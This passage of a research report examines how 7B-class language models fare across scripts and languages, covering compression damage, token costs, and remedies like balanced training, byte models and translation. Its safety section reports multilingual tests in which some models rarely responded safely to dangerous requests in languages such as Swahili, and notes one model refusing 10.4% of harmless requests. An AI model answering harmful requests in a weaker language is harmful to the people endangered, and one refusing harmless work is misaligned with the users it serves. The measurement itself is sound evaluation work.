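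Accuracy recovered much less than perplexity. On Global MMLU, Qwen's score in Korean fell from 50.0% to 28.1% after compression and rose to only 35.9% with the correction. Across the eight non-English languages, the correction restored 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17% in Llama.

Compression also damaged Korean more than English, although their scores fell by similar amounts, 22 and 23 points. Guessing scores 25% on this test, and the compressed model kept only 12% of its original margin above that level in Korean, compared with 42% in English.

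Thomas also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, where it regained only 8.5% of the accuracy lost outside English. The figure was 26.5% for Korean and 17.0% for Arabic, but accuracy in French, Spanish and Russian stayed level or fell slightly. Doubling the size of the correction and training it for longer made results worse in every language. Larger models may have more spare capacity to absorb rounding errors, which would leave less for a correction to repair. Thomas cites a 2025 study by Borgersen and Goodwin that found no extra harm outside English when they compressed a 70B Llama model more gently.

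### Tokens that a compressed model can't choose

Rounding can also make two tokens always score the same, an effect that averages can miss. Each token in the vocabulary gets its score from its own row of parameters in the output layer. Suppose two rows begin (0.31, 0.12) and (0.29, 0.11). With a step of 0.1, both become (0.30, 0.10). If the rest of the two rows also matches after rounding, the tokens always tie, and neither can be the single best choice. Pappalardo calls such tokens silenced.

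Compressing Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, silenced 3,827 tokens from recognizable scripts across all the settings tested, from 8 bits down to 2. Only 266 of them were Latin, although Latin tokens make up most of the vocabulary. The largest groups were Korean (964), Chinese (603) and Thai (578). Tokens that rarely appear in training end up with short, nearly identical rows, and rounding merges those rows first.

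At a more typical 8 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 298 tokens, 196 of them Thai and 5 Latin. Pappalardo found no sign that this affects ordinary writing. In 32 million positions of Wikipedia text, none of the 7B model's lost tokens was ever the correct next token, because the tokenizer builds the same words from other pieces. The 0.5B model lost 550 of its 2,550 Thai tokens at 8 bits, yet its Thai score on Belebele didn't fall.

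Many compressed models avoid the problem because their output layer stays at 16 bits, but the GGUF format, which accounts for about 40% of quantized downloads in Pappalardo's count, compresses that layer. Even then, a silenced token can appear if the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as most chat programs do. The result is therefore better evidence of how poorly some models learn Thai tokens than of harm to Thai users.

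### One conversation in three languages

Extra tokens affect users more directly. They raise the price, because hosting companies charge by the token, and slow the response, because a model writes one token at a time. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares token counts for the same FLORES sentences in English and the languages of India. With Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer, Hindi needs 4.43 times as many tokens as English, and Odia needs 9.73 times as many.

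The table applies those ratios to the support chat. The prices are 11 cents per million input tokens and 34 cents per million output tokens, which Somide lists for Llama 4, an open-weight model larger than the 7B class. The speed is 32 tokens per second, which Salamanca and colleagues measured for their 3.35B model at 4 bits on an iPhone 17 Pro. A 7B model would be slower on the same phone.

| | English | Hindi | Odia |
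|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 800 | 3,544 | 7,784 |
| Output tokens | 400 | 1,772 | 3,892 |
| Price of 100,000 chats | $22 | $99 | $218 |
| Time to write the reply | 13 seconds | 55 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Chats that fit in 8,192 tokens | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

For a business, even the Odia price is low. The delay and the lost context are more serious on a phone, where long waits make conversation impractical and memory limits the context window. On an iPhone 13, the same 3.35B model generated about 10 tokens per second, so the Odia reply would take six and a half minutes.

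*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) divides the context window by the token ratio. By this measure, an 8,192-token window holds as much Odia as an 842-token window holds English. A single support chat doesn't fit, so the model would lose the start of the customer's message before finishing its reply.

These figures apply when the user writes and the model answers in the same language, and when chats split into tokens the way FLORES sentences do. If a developer adds fixed instructions in English to every chat, those instructions use the same number of tokens for every user, and the ratio shrinks. The tokenizer affects the ratio even more. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the ratios are 1.57 for Hindi and 5.01 for Odia.

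Users can save tokens by typing in Latin letters, but accuracy may drop. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, romanized Hindi takes 43% as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari. *Cost-Performance Optimization for Processing Low-Resource Language Tasks Using Commercial LLMs* (Nag, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) tested romanization with GPT-4, a closed model. Romanizing text in Indian languages cut the cost of classification tasks by more than 70% but lowered accuracy by an average of 7% to 19%, depending on the task.

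### Safe responses by language

A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not do so in other languages. Salamanca and colleagues measured how often open-weight models responded safely in the ten languages of the MultiJail test. All the models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, so they are smaller than the 7B class.

| Model | Average safe-response rate | Lowest rate in any language |
|---|---|---|
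| Tiny Aya Global | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 1.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 66.2% | 19.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.4% | 27.0% |

The top four models' average scores are within 6 points of each other, but their lowest scores in any one language range from 1.6% to 87.0%. A developer who checked only the averages would miss that one of these models almost never gave a usable safe answer in one language.

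A low rate of safe responses doesn't always mean that a model gives many unsafe ones. Qwen3-4B had its lowest rate in Swahili, where 91% of its responses were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. Ministral also did worst in Swahili, but its failure was more serious, with 44% of responses invalid and 37% unsafe. Swahili uses Latin letters, so these results aren't evidence of a script gap. Salamanca and colleagues attribute their own model's more even results largely to safety examples in each language during training. That model also refused 10.4% of harmless English requests, compared with 3.6% for Gemma.

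### Who pays, and how much is known about harm

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 22 languages and found that using it in many Indian languages cost nearly five times as much as in English. Speakers of the languages with higher token costs and poorer results also tended to be less able to afford the service to begin with.

GPT-3.5 could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, which hurt its performance. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved its results in most languages, but most news articles in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one example. Context windows are now much larger, so the problem mainly affects long documents and devices with little memory.

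Exchange rates can add to the cost. Hosting companies usually charge in dollars. By Somide's figures, a dollar cost about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,361 in June 2026. A Nigerian company with an unchanged dollar bill would therefore pay about 51% more in naira, whatever language its customers use.

Running a model on the user's own device avoids these bills, so compression is especially valuable where computing is expensive. Hossain and colleagues point to South Asia, where more than 230 million people speak Bangla and large models are often inaccessible. For these users, the fair comparison may be between a compressed model and no model.

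Evidence of harm in actual use is much more limited than evidence from tests. The cost figures are calculated from price lists and token counts, not taken from users' bills. Marchisio and colleagues' human judges rated only a 103B model, in five languages with plenty of text online. The Indian health message study comes closest to real use because mothers and pregnant women wrote the messages, but it measured how often models mislabelled the messages, not what happened to the women. Researchers would need to follow people using compressed 7B-class models in languages such as Amharic or Odia to find out how often a slow, truncated or wrong answer leads someone to give up or make a bad decision.

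## Which remedies have worked at this size?

No remedy tested so far closes the script gap in a 7B-class model, but several narrow it. Training on a balanced mixture of languages from the start improves writing most. Translating questions into English mainly helps models that read a language badly. Replacing tokens with bytes, a possible fix for unfair tokenizers, helped Latin-script languages in an 8-billion-parameter test but made little difference to most others. Much of the best evidence comes from models just below or well above the 7B class.

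### Balancing the languages from the start

Cohere's Tiny Aya covers 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters. Its design begins with the tokenizer. Developers usually sample text for the tokenizer in the same proportions as the training data. Salamanca and colleagues instead gave language *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ / Σ (*d*ₙ × *b*ₙ).

Here *d* is the language's weight in the training data, and *b* is the weight of its bucket, a group of languages that share both a family and a script. An example with invented weights shows the effect:

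| Language | Data weight (*d*) | Bucket weight (*b*) | Product | Share of tokenizer sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 62% |
| Hindi | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Khmer | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 15% |

Khmer's share of the sample triples, although the vocabulary is no larger than before.

The team used the same language groups to balance the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Many of the 70 languages had almost no instruction-tuning examples, so the team translated prompts into them. For some of these prompts, three much larger models each wrote an answer in the target language, and one of the three then combined the best parts. English was still the most common language in every mixture.

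The table compares the result with two slightly larger models. Translation scores are chrF, and GPT-4.1 scored the open-ended answers.

| Test | Languages | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 66 | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| Translation (WMT24++) | 55 | 46.0 | 41.9 | 40.1 |
| Open-ended answers, general prompts | 66 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
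| Open-ended answers, technical prompts | 66 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 76.7 |
| School mathematics | 35 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| Knowledge (Global MMLU) | 42 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Local exams (INCLUDE) | 44 | 45.1 | 48.9 | 56.9 |

Tiny Aya leads in translation and on general open-ended prompts but trails on knowledge and mathematics. It is also well behind Qwen3.5-4B on technical prompts, many of which are about code and mathematics. But its scores vary much less across languages, with a standard deviation of 6.2 on the general prompts, compared with 24.9 for Gemma. In mathematics it averaged 39.2% in African languages, about twice the score of either rival, even though its overall average was lower. Nearly all of those languages use Latin letters, so the benefit of balance isn't specific to non-Latin scripts.

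On WMT24++, Tiny Aya beat Gemma in 46 of 55 languages by one count in the paper and 41 by another. It fell behind in Thai and in European languages with plenty of text, which is roughly what one would expect from giving other languages more emphasis.

These models differ in too many ways to show which part of the recipe mattered. The regional variants are a cleaner comparison, because they all start from the same pretrained model. The team tuned copies on data for particular regions, then merged each copy with the global model. The simplest form of merging is a weighted average of the two sets of parameters:

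merged = *α* × regional + (1 − *α*) × global.

The South Asian variant gained 5.5 chrF points over the global model in translation from English, while the African one gained 1.7. All nine South Asian languages use non-Latin scripts, seven in total, but Amharic is the only one of the ten African languages that does. But the variants whose regional data left out African languages did significantly worse in them, even after merging.

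### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model needs only 256 basic symbols and a few special ones, so no script lacks vocabulary entries. But the byte premium remains, and switching to bytes would mostly lengthen English token sequences while changing little for some other scripts. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that three current tokenizers already encode most Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Armenian and Amharic characters byte by byte.

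Many byte-level designs keep sequences short by grouping bytes into larger units before the main part of the model processes them. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared AU-Net, an 8B model that groups bytes into words, with an ordinary model that uses Llama 3's tokenizer. The two models were similar in size, trained on the same data and ran at nearly the same speed. The next table groups their scores on a multilingual MMLU by script, weighting each language equally.

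| Languages | Tokens | Bytes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.6 | 51.1 | +1.5 |
| 16 other Latin-script languages | 33.1 | 35.1 | +2.0 |
| 10 non-Latin languages | 28.6 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 33.0 | 28.0 | −5.0 |

With Chinese included among the non-Latin languages, the script gap grew from 4.1 points to 6.5. This is probably because bytes let a model reuse spellings, and Portuguese or Dutch words often share runs of letters with English words, while Telugu words never do. Chinese did badly because AU-Net uses spaces to find words, and Chinese is written without them.

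However, the training text was almost entirely English, and random guessing would score 25% on these questions, so neither model knew enough Hindi or Thai for the comparison to be a fair test of byte-level modeling. A byte-level model trained on plenty of Hindi might perform quite differently.

Converting an existing model to work on bytes takes less compute than training a new one. In the method introduced by *Bolmo* (2025), a small added network learns to split bytes into groups where the old tokenizer would have cut the text, and the original model then processes the groups. Conversion can therefore preserve the old tokenizer's disparity between languages. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) audited Bwen-8B, a conversion of Qwen3-8B, in 17 languages written in Indian and Southeast Asian scripts. Qwen3's own tokenizer used 6.10 times as many units per character for these languages as for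 English, and the converted model used 6.19 times as many.

Kim proposes deleting every cut that falls inside a written character, such as between a consonant and its vowel sign. That would reduce the ratio to 2.25 and leave English unchanged. Kim trained small networks to place the cuts but not a full language model, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

A simpler conversion skips the grouping. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model well above the 7B class, from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training in Chinese and English. On Chinese tasks that involve individual characters, its score rose from 81.6 to 93.9. It lost 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam and some other tests, and it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. It also lost some knowledge about Chinese characters, such as how to pronounce them. The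 project focused on Chinese, so these results provide little evidence about scripts such as Thai or Devanagari.

### Pretraining in one alphabet

If different scripts prevent languages from sharing tokens, a developer could convert all the training text to one script. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. They trained one set of models on text in each language's usual script, another on text in Latin letters, and a third on text in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which spells words by sound. In a fourth approach, they pretrained on the usual scripts and switched to Latin letters only for the final training on each task.

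The table gives results for the largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the intent task is to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant. The new languages are Arabic, Bengali, Greek and French, which appeared only in the task training.

| Task | Usual script | IPA | Latin letters | Latin letters for the task only |
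|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, original languages | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Intent, original languages | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L), original languages | 22.0 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 20.3 |
| Inference, new languages | 68.1 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Intent, new languages | 61.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 | 57.5 |

Romanized pretraining did better on every row. It also used fewer tokens, with the same text taking 33 billion in Latin letters and 50 billion in the usual scripts.

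The approach raised average scores but didn't narrow the script gap. On inference in the original languages, English, Spanish and Polish gained 1.9 points on average, and so did the five languages with other scripts, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 7.9 points. On intent, the Latin-script languages gained more, 2.8 points compared with 1.5 for the others. The approach helped most with languages absent from the model's pretraining data. Bengali, for instance, rose from 66.2 to 75.6 on inference.

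Summaries look more promising, with average gains of 4.5 points across Russian, Hindi, Urdu and Tamil and 1.2 across English and Spanish, but these scores compare romanized summaries with romanized references. A Hindi reader would want Devanagari, and converting back is unreliable because romanization discards information. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that conversion.

The last column matters most to anyone who already has a 7B-class model. Romanizing text only at the end made results in the original languages much worse, with Hindi falling from 76.6 to 65.6 on inference. Polish fell by 26 points even though romanization does little more than strip its accents, so unfamiliar letters can't be the whole explanation. Late romanization did help GPT-2 Large, an old English-only model, raising its average intent score from 45.0 to 60.9. The effect seems to depend on whether the model can already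 read the original script. Most current 7B-class models can read the major scripts, so late romanization is more likely to harm them than earlier models.

None of these eight languages uses Chinese characters, which lose far more when romanized. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) compared models that classify text but don't write it, each trained on a single language. Romanization lowered the average score over five tasks from 78.4 to 74.0 in Chinese, but by less than half a point in Arabic and Hindi. Replacing words with English translations during pretraining, described earlier, avoids ambiguous spellings but needs a large dictionary for every language.

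### Extending an existing model

Most groups can't afford to pretrain a model from scratch. They can take a 7B-class model and extend it, usually in this order:

1. Train a tokenizer on text in the new language, and add the entries that the model's own vocabulary lacks.
2. Give each new entry a vector. A common starting point is the average of the vectors for the pieces it replaces.
3. Resume pretraining on text in the new language, mixed with English and often code.
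4. Repeat the instruction tuning, with examples in the new language.

The first two steps require few extra resources. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector and separate vectors for input and output, 20,000 new entries add about 164 million parameters, or 2% of an 8B model. These steps matter less for recent models with large vocabularies, except in scripts such as N'Ko that those vocabularies still cover poorly.

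The mixture in the third step protects the model's existing skills. In early trials for *One Byte, One Token*, the model lost abilities when it was trained on a narrow set of texts first. Training on ordinary data afterwards restored its usual behaviour but not those abilities. Mixing both kinds of data from the start worked better.

SEA-LION, a family of 8B and 9B models for 11 Southeast Asian languages, is an example of continued pretraining at this size. Its developers trained existing Llama and Gemma models on another 200 billion tokens of English, code and regional text, then tuned them in several stages. Salamanca and colleagues describe its results on Southeast Asian tests as state of the art. Some of the region's languages use the Latin script, so a good average across all of them doesn't show how much the gap between Latin and non-Latin scripts shrank.

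Starting from an existing model was probably the right choice for SEA-LION. Its 200 billion tokens are split among English, code and the region's languages, which would leave each language with far fewer tokens than Longpre and colleagues found are needed for training from scratch to work better.

Reinforcement learning is another way to adapt a finished model. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-8B and tested the model in 14 languages on the kinds of reasoning problem used in training. Training in English raised accuracy by 11.0 points in English, by an average of 8.7 in six other Latin-script languages and by 7.6 in seven non-Latin ones. Skills learned in English carried over well, even to Thai (9.7 points) and Bengali (7.2), but the gap between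 Latin and non-Latin languages grew by about a point.

Training in Chinese instead, with the better of two reward schemes, raised Chinese scores by 14.1 points and English scores by 8.3. The average gain over all 14 languages was 7.6 points, slightly below the 8.3-point average from English training. That trade-off suits a developer who cares about one language. However, these gains were on types of problem the model had practised, and they may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

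### Models built to translate

A developer can also train a small model for translation alone. Examples in the 7B class include Tencent's Hunyuan-MT-7B and the older Tower, a version of Llama 2 that was further pretrained in ten languages and then tuned on translation tasks. The most useful comparison for judging whether size is the limit is between a general model and a specialist from the same family, both just below this class in size.

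Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya with Gemma 3 4B and TranslateGemma 4B, Google's specialized translation model. The table shows how many languages Tiny Aya translated better than each model did.

| Test | Against Gemma 3 4B | Against TranslateGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 43 of 66 | 27 of 66 |
| WMT24++ | 41 of 55 | 12 of 55 |

Specialization evidently improved Gemma's translation a great deal without making the model much larger, so something other than size must have limited the general version, most likely how little of its training involved translation. Tiny Aya, which also handles chat and mathematics, matched the specialized model's average on both tests and varied less between languages. Better-balanced training data can apparently provide much of the same benefit as specialization.

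Size still matters, as the earlier translation results showed that larger models write other languages better than small ones. The comparison also pools languages of every script, so it can't show whether specialization helps Tamil more than Swahili.

### Translating the question into English first

People who can't retrain a model can translate each question into English, let the model answer, and translate the answer back if necessary. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with several ways of prompting a model directly. The table gives scores for Llama 2 70B in languages that each make up less than 1% of the web. That model is ten times the size of the 7B class, and its figures are dated because it is from 2023, but the team found the same pattern in Mistral 7B.

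| Task | Original language | Google Translate | NLLB 3.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 5.6 | 50.0 | 39.7 |
| Cause and effect | 48.0 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Inference | 36.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| Short factual answers | 10.4 | 43.1 | 24.7 |
| Summaries | 26.8 | 36.7 | 36.2 |

Translating the questions raised the mathematics score from almost nothing to 50%. The translated prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, but that doesn't explain the gain, because the same instruction in the original language left the score at 5.6. Translation helped because the model could already do the arithmetic and had been failing to understand the questions.

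NLLB, an open translation model that can run locally, recovered most of the benefit on four of the five tasks, but it adds 3.3 billion parameters to what must be held in memory. Answers were generally more accurate when the translation was better.

Translation into English helps a model less if it already reads the original language well. In the fact-checking study described earlier, it helped Llama 3.1 8B far more than Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone considering translation for a current model should measure the gain in the language they need before paying for a translator.

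Translation can also make a question unanswerable. In one Swahili exam item, the task is to complete a proverb about generosity and spite. In English, the options become "the outer eye", "long dragon", "sedation" and "smallpox", from which the proverb can't be recovered. On exams that draw on local language and society, translation lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, two large models with strong Chinese. It raised Llama 2 70B's scores in every language, presumably because that model handled the originals so poorly that even a flawed translation was an improvement.

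Real users' questions need local cultural knowledge more often than test questions do. Liu and colleagues took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in ten languages and had GPT-4o judge which ones needed such knowledge. Between 30% and 74% did, depending on the language. When GPT-4o scored the answers, ChatGPT's direct answers in Chinese beat the translated ones in 45% of cases and lost in 25%. For Llama 2 70B, the direct answers won in 20% of cases and lost in 50%.

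Translating through English also makes writing worse. Qwen1.5-72B scored 41.3 when it summarized Chinese news in Chinese, but 31.3 when Google translated the article into English and the summary back into Chinese. The same model's mathematics score rose slightly with translation, from 78.8 to 81.6.

### Choosing the script for reasoning

Users can also control the script in which a reasoning model writes out its working. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, did this by blocking tokens from every other script. If *z*ₜ is the model's score for token *t* and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, then

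*p*(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ), summed over every *u* in *A*,

and every token outside *A* has a probability of zero. The control ends with the reasoning, so the model remains free to answer in the user's language.

The team tested it on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The models were DeepSeek's R1-trained versions of Llama and Qwen. For puzzles in Hindi, accuracy was as follows:

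| Model size | No control | Devanagari only | Latin only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 33% | 3% | 71% | 49% |
| 32B | 39% | 5% | 60% | 28% |
| 14B | 32% | 6% | 46% | 41% |

Reasoning in Latin script more than doubled the 70B model's score and raised the 14B model's by 14 points. Forcing the models to reason in Devanagari, which a Hindi reader might prefer, left them almost unable to solve the puzzles. Latin-script reasoning also raised average accuracy across the three models from 31% to 45% in Arabic and from 32% to 53% in Japanese.

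The script control has to suit the language. Allowing only Chinese characters lowered accuracy on French puzzles from 70% to 51%, and allowing only Latin letters lowered it on Chinese puzzles from 66% to 56%. Arabic was an exception. The 32B model did best there, at 81%, when it could use both Arabic and Chinese characters, and reached 49% with Latin letters alone. Nobody has explained this result, but it is a reason not to assume that Latin script is the best choice for every model.

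Wang and colleagues didn't test script control at 7B or 8B, but their results without it suggest it would be less effective at those sizes. Across all the puzzles, the 8B version of Llama averaged 46% in English but only 11% in both Hindi and French. French already uses Latin letters, so restricting the model to them wouldn't remove whatever makes French difficult for it. Prompting the model to reason in English might help more. The full R1 model averaged 93% in Hindi and 98% in English without script control, so it had little room to improve.

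The puzzles supply every fact needed to solve them, so they can't show whether a model loses local knowledge when it reasons in English. The Swahili proverb suggests it could. Either way, a Hindi speaker who doesn't read English can no longer check the model's reasoning.

### Which remedies improve reading, and which improve writing?

Translating the question and controlling the reasoning script both work around weak comprehension, but neither teaches the model to write in the target language. When Llama 2 70B summarized articles in the less common languages, giving the instructions in English raised its score from 26.8 to 35.3. Translating the whole article added only another 1.4 points, and Google's translator produced the final text. The fluency of that text therefore depends on the translator, which is also likely to be weaker for languages such as Khmer or Amharic.

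Using bytes also seems to help with reading a language more than writing it, at least in Latin script. In 23 Latin-script languages, many of them regional ones with little text, AU-Net raised the average BLEU score from 20.9 to 24.6 for translation into English, but only from 8.0 to 8.7 for translation from English. An Occitan word's resemblance to a French one is enough to work out what it means but not how to spell it.

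Tiny Aya, by contrast, translates into most languages better than Gemma 3 4B and stays in the right language more often, but has no advantage on multiple-choice knowledge. In an automatic check of answers to the general prompts, 97.4% of its lines were in the language of the prompt, compared with 94.1% of Gemma's. Tiny Aya's developers trained it on examples of good answers in all 70 languages. The regional variants gained most in translation from English, which is a writing task. The correction for quantized models likewise improves text prediction more than exam scores.

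To sort Tamil messages by topic, it may be enough to translate them before passing them to an existing 7B-class model. For replying in Tamil, the evidence better supports using a model that its developers trained on a lot of Tamil, even if it has half as many parameters.
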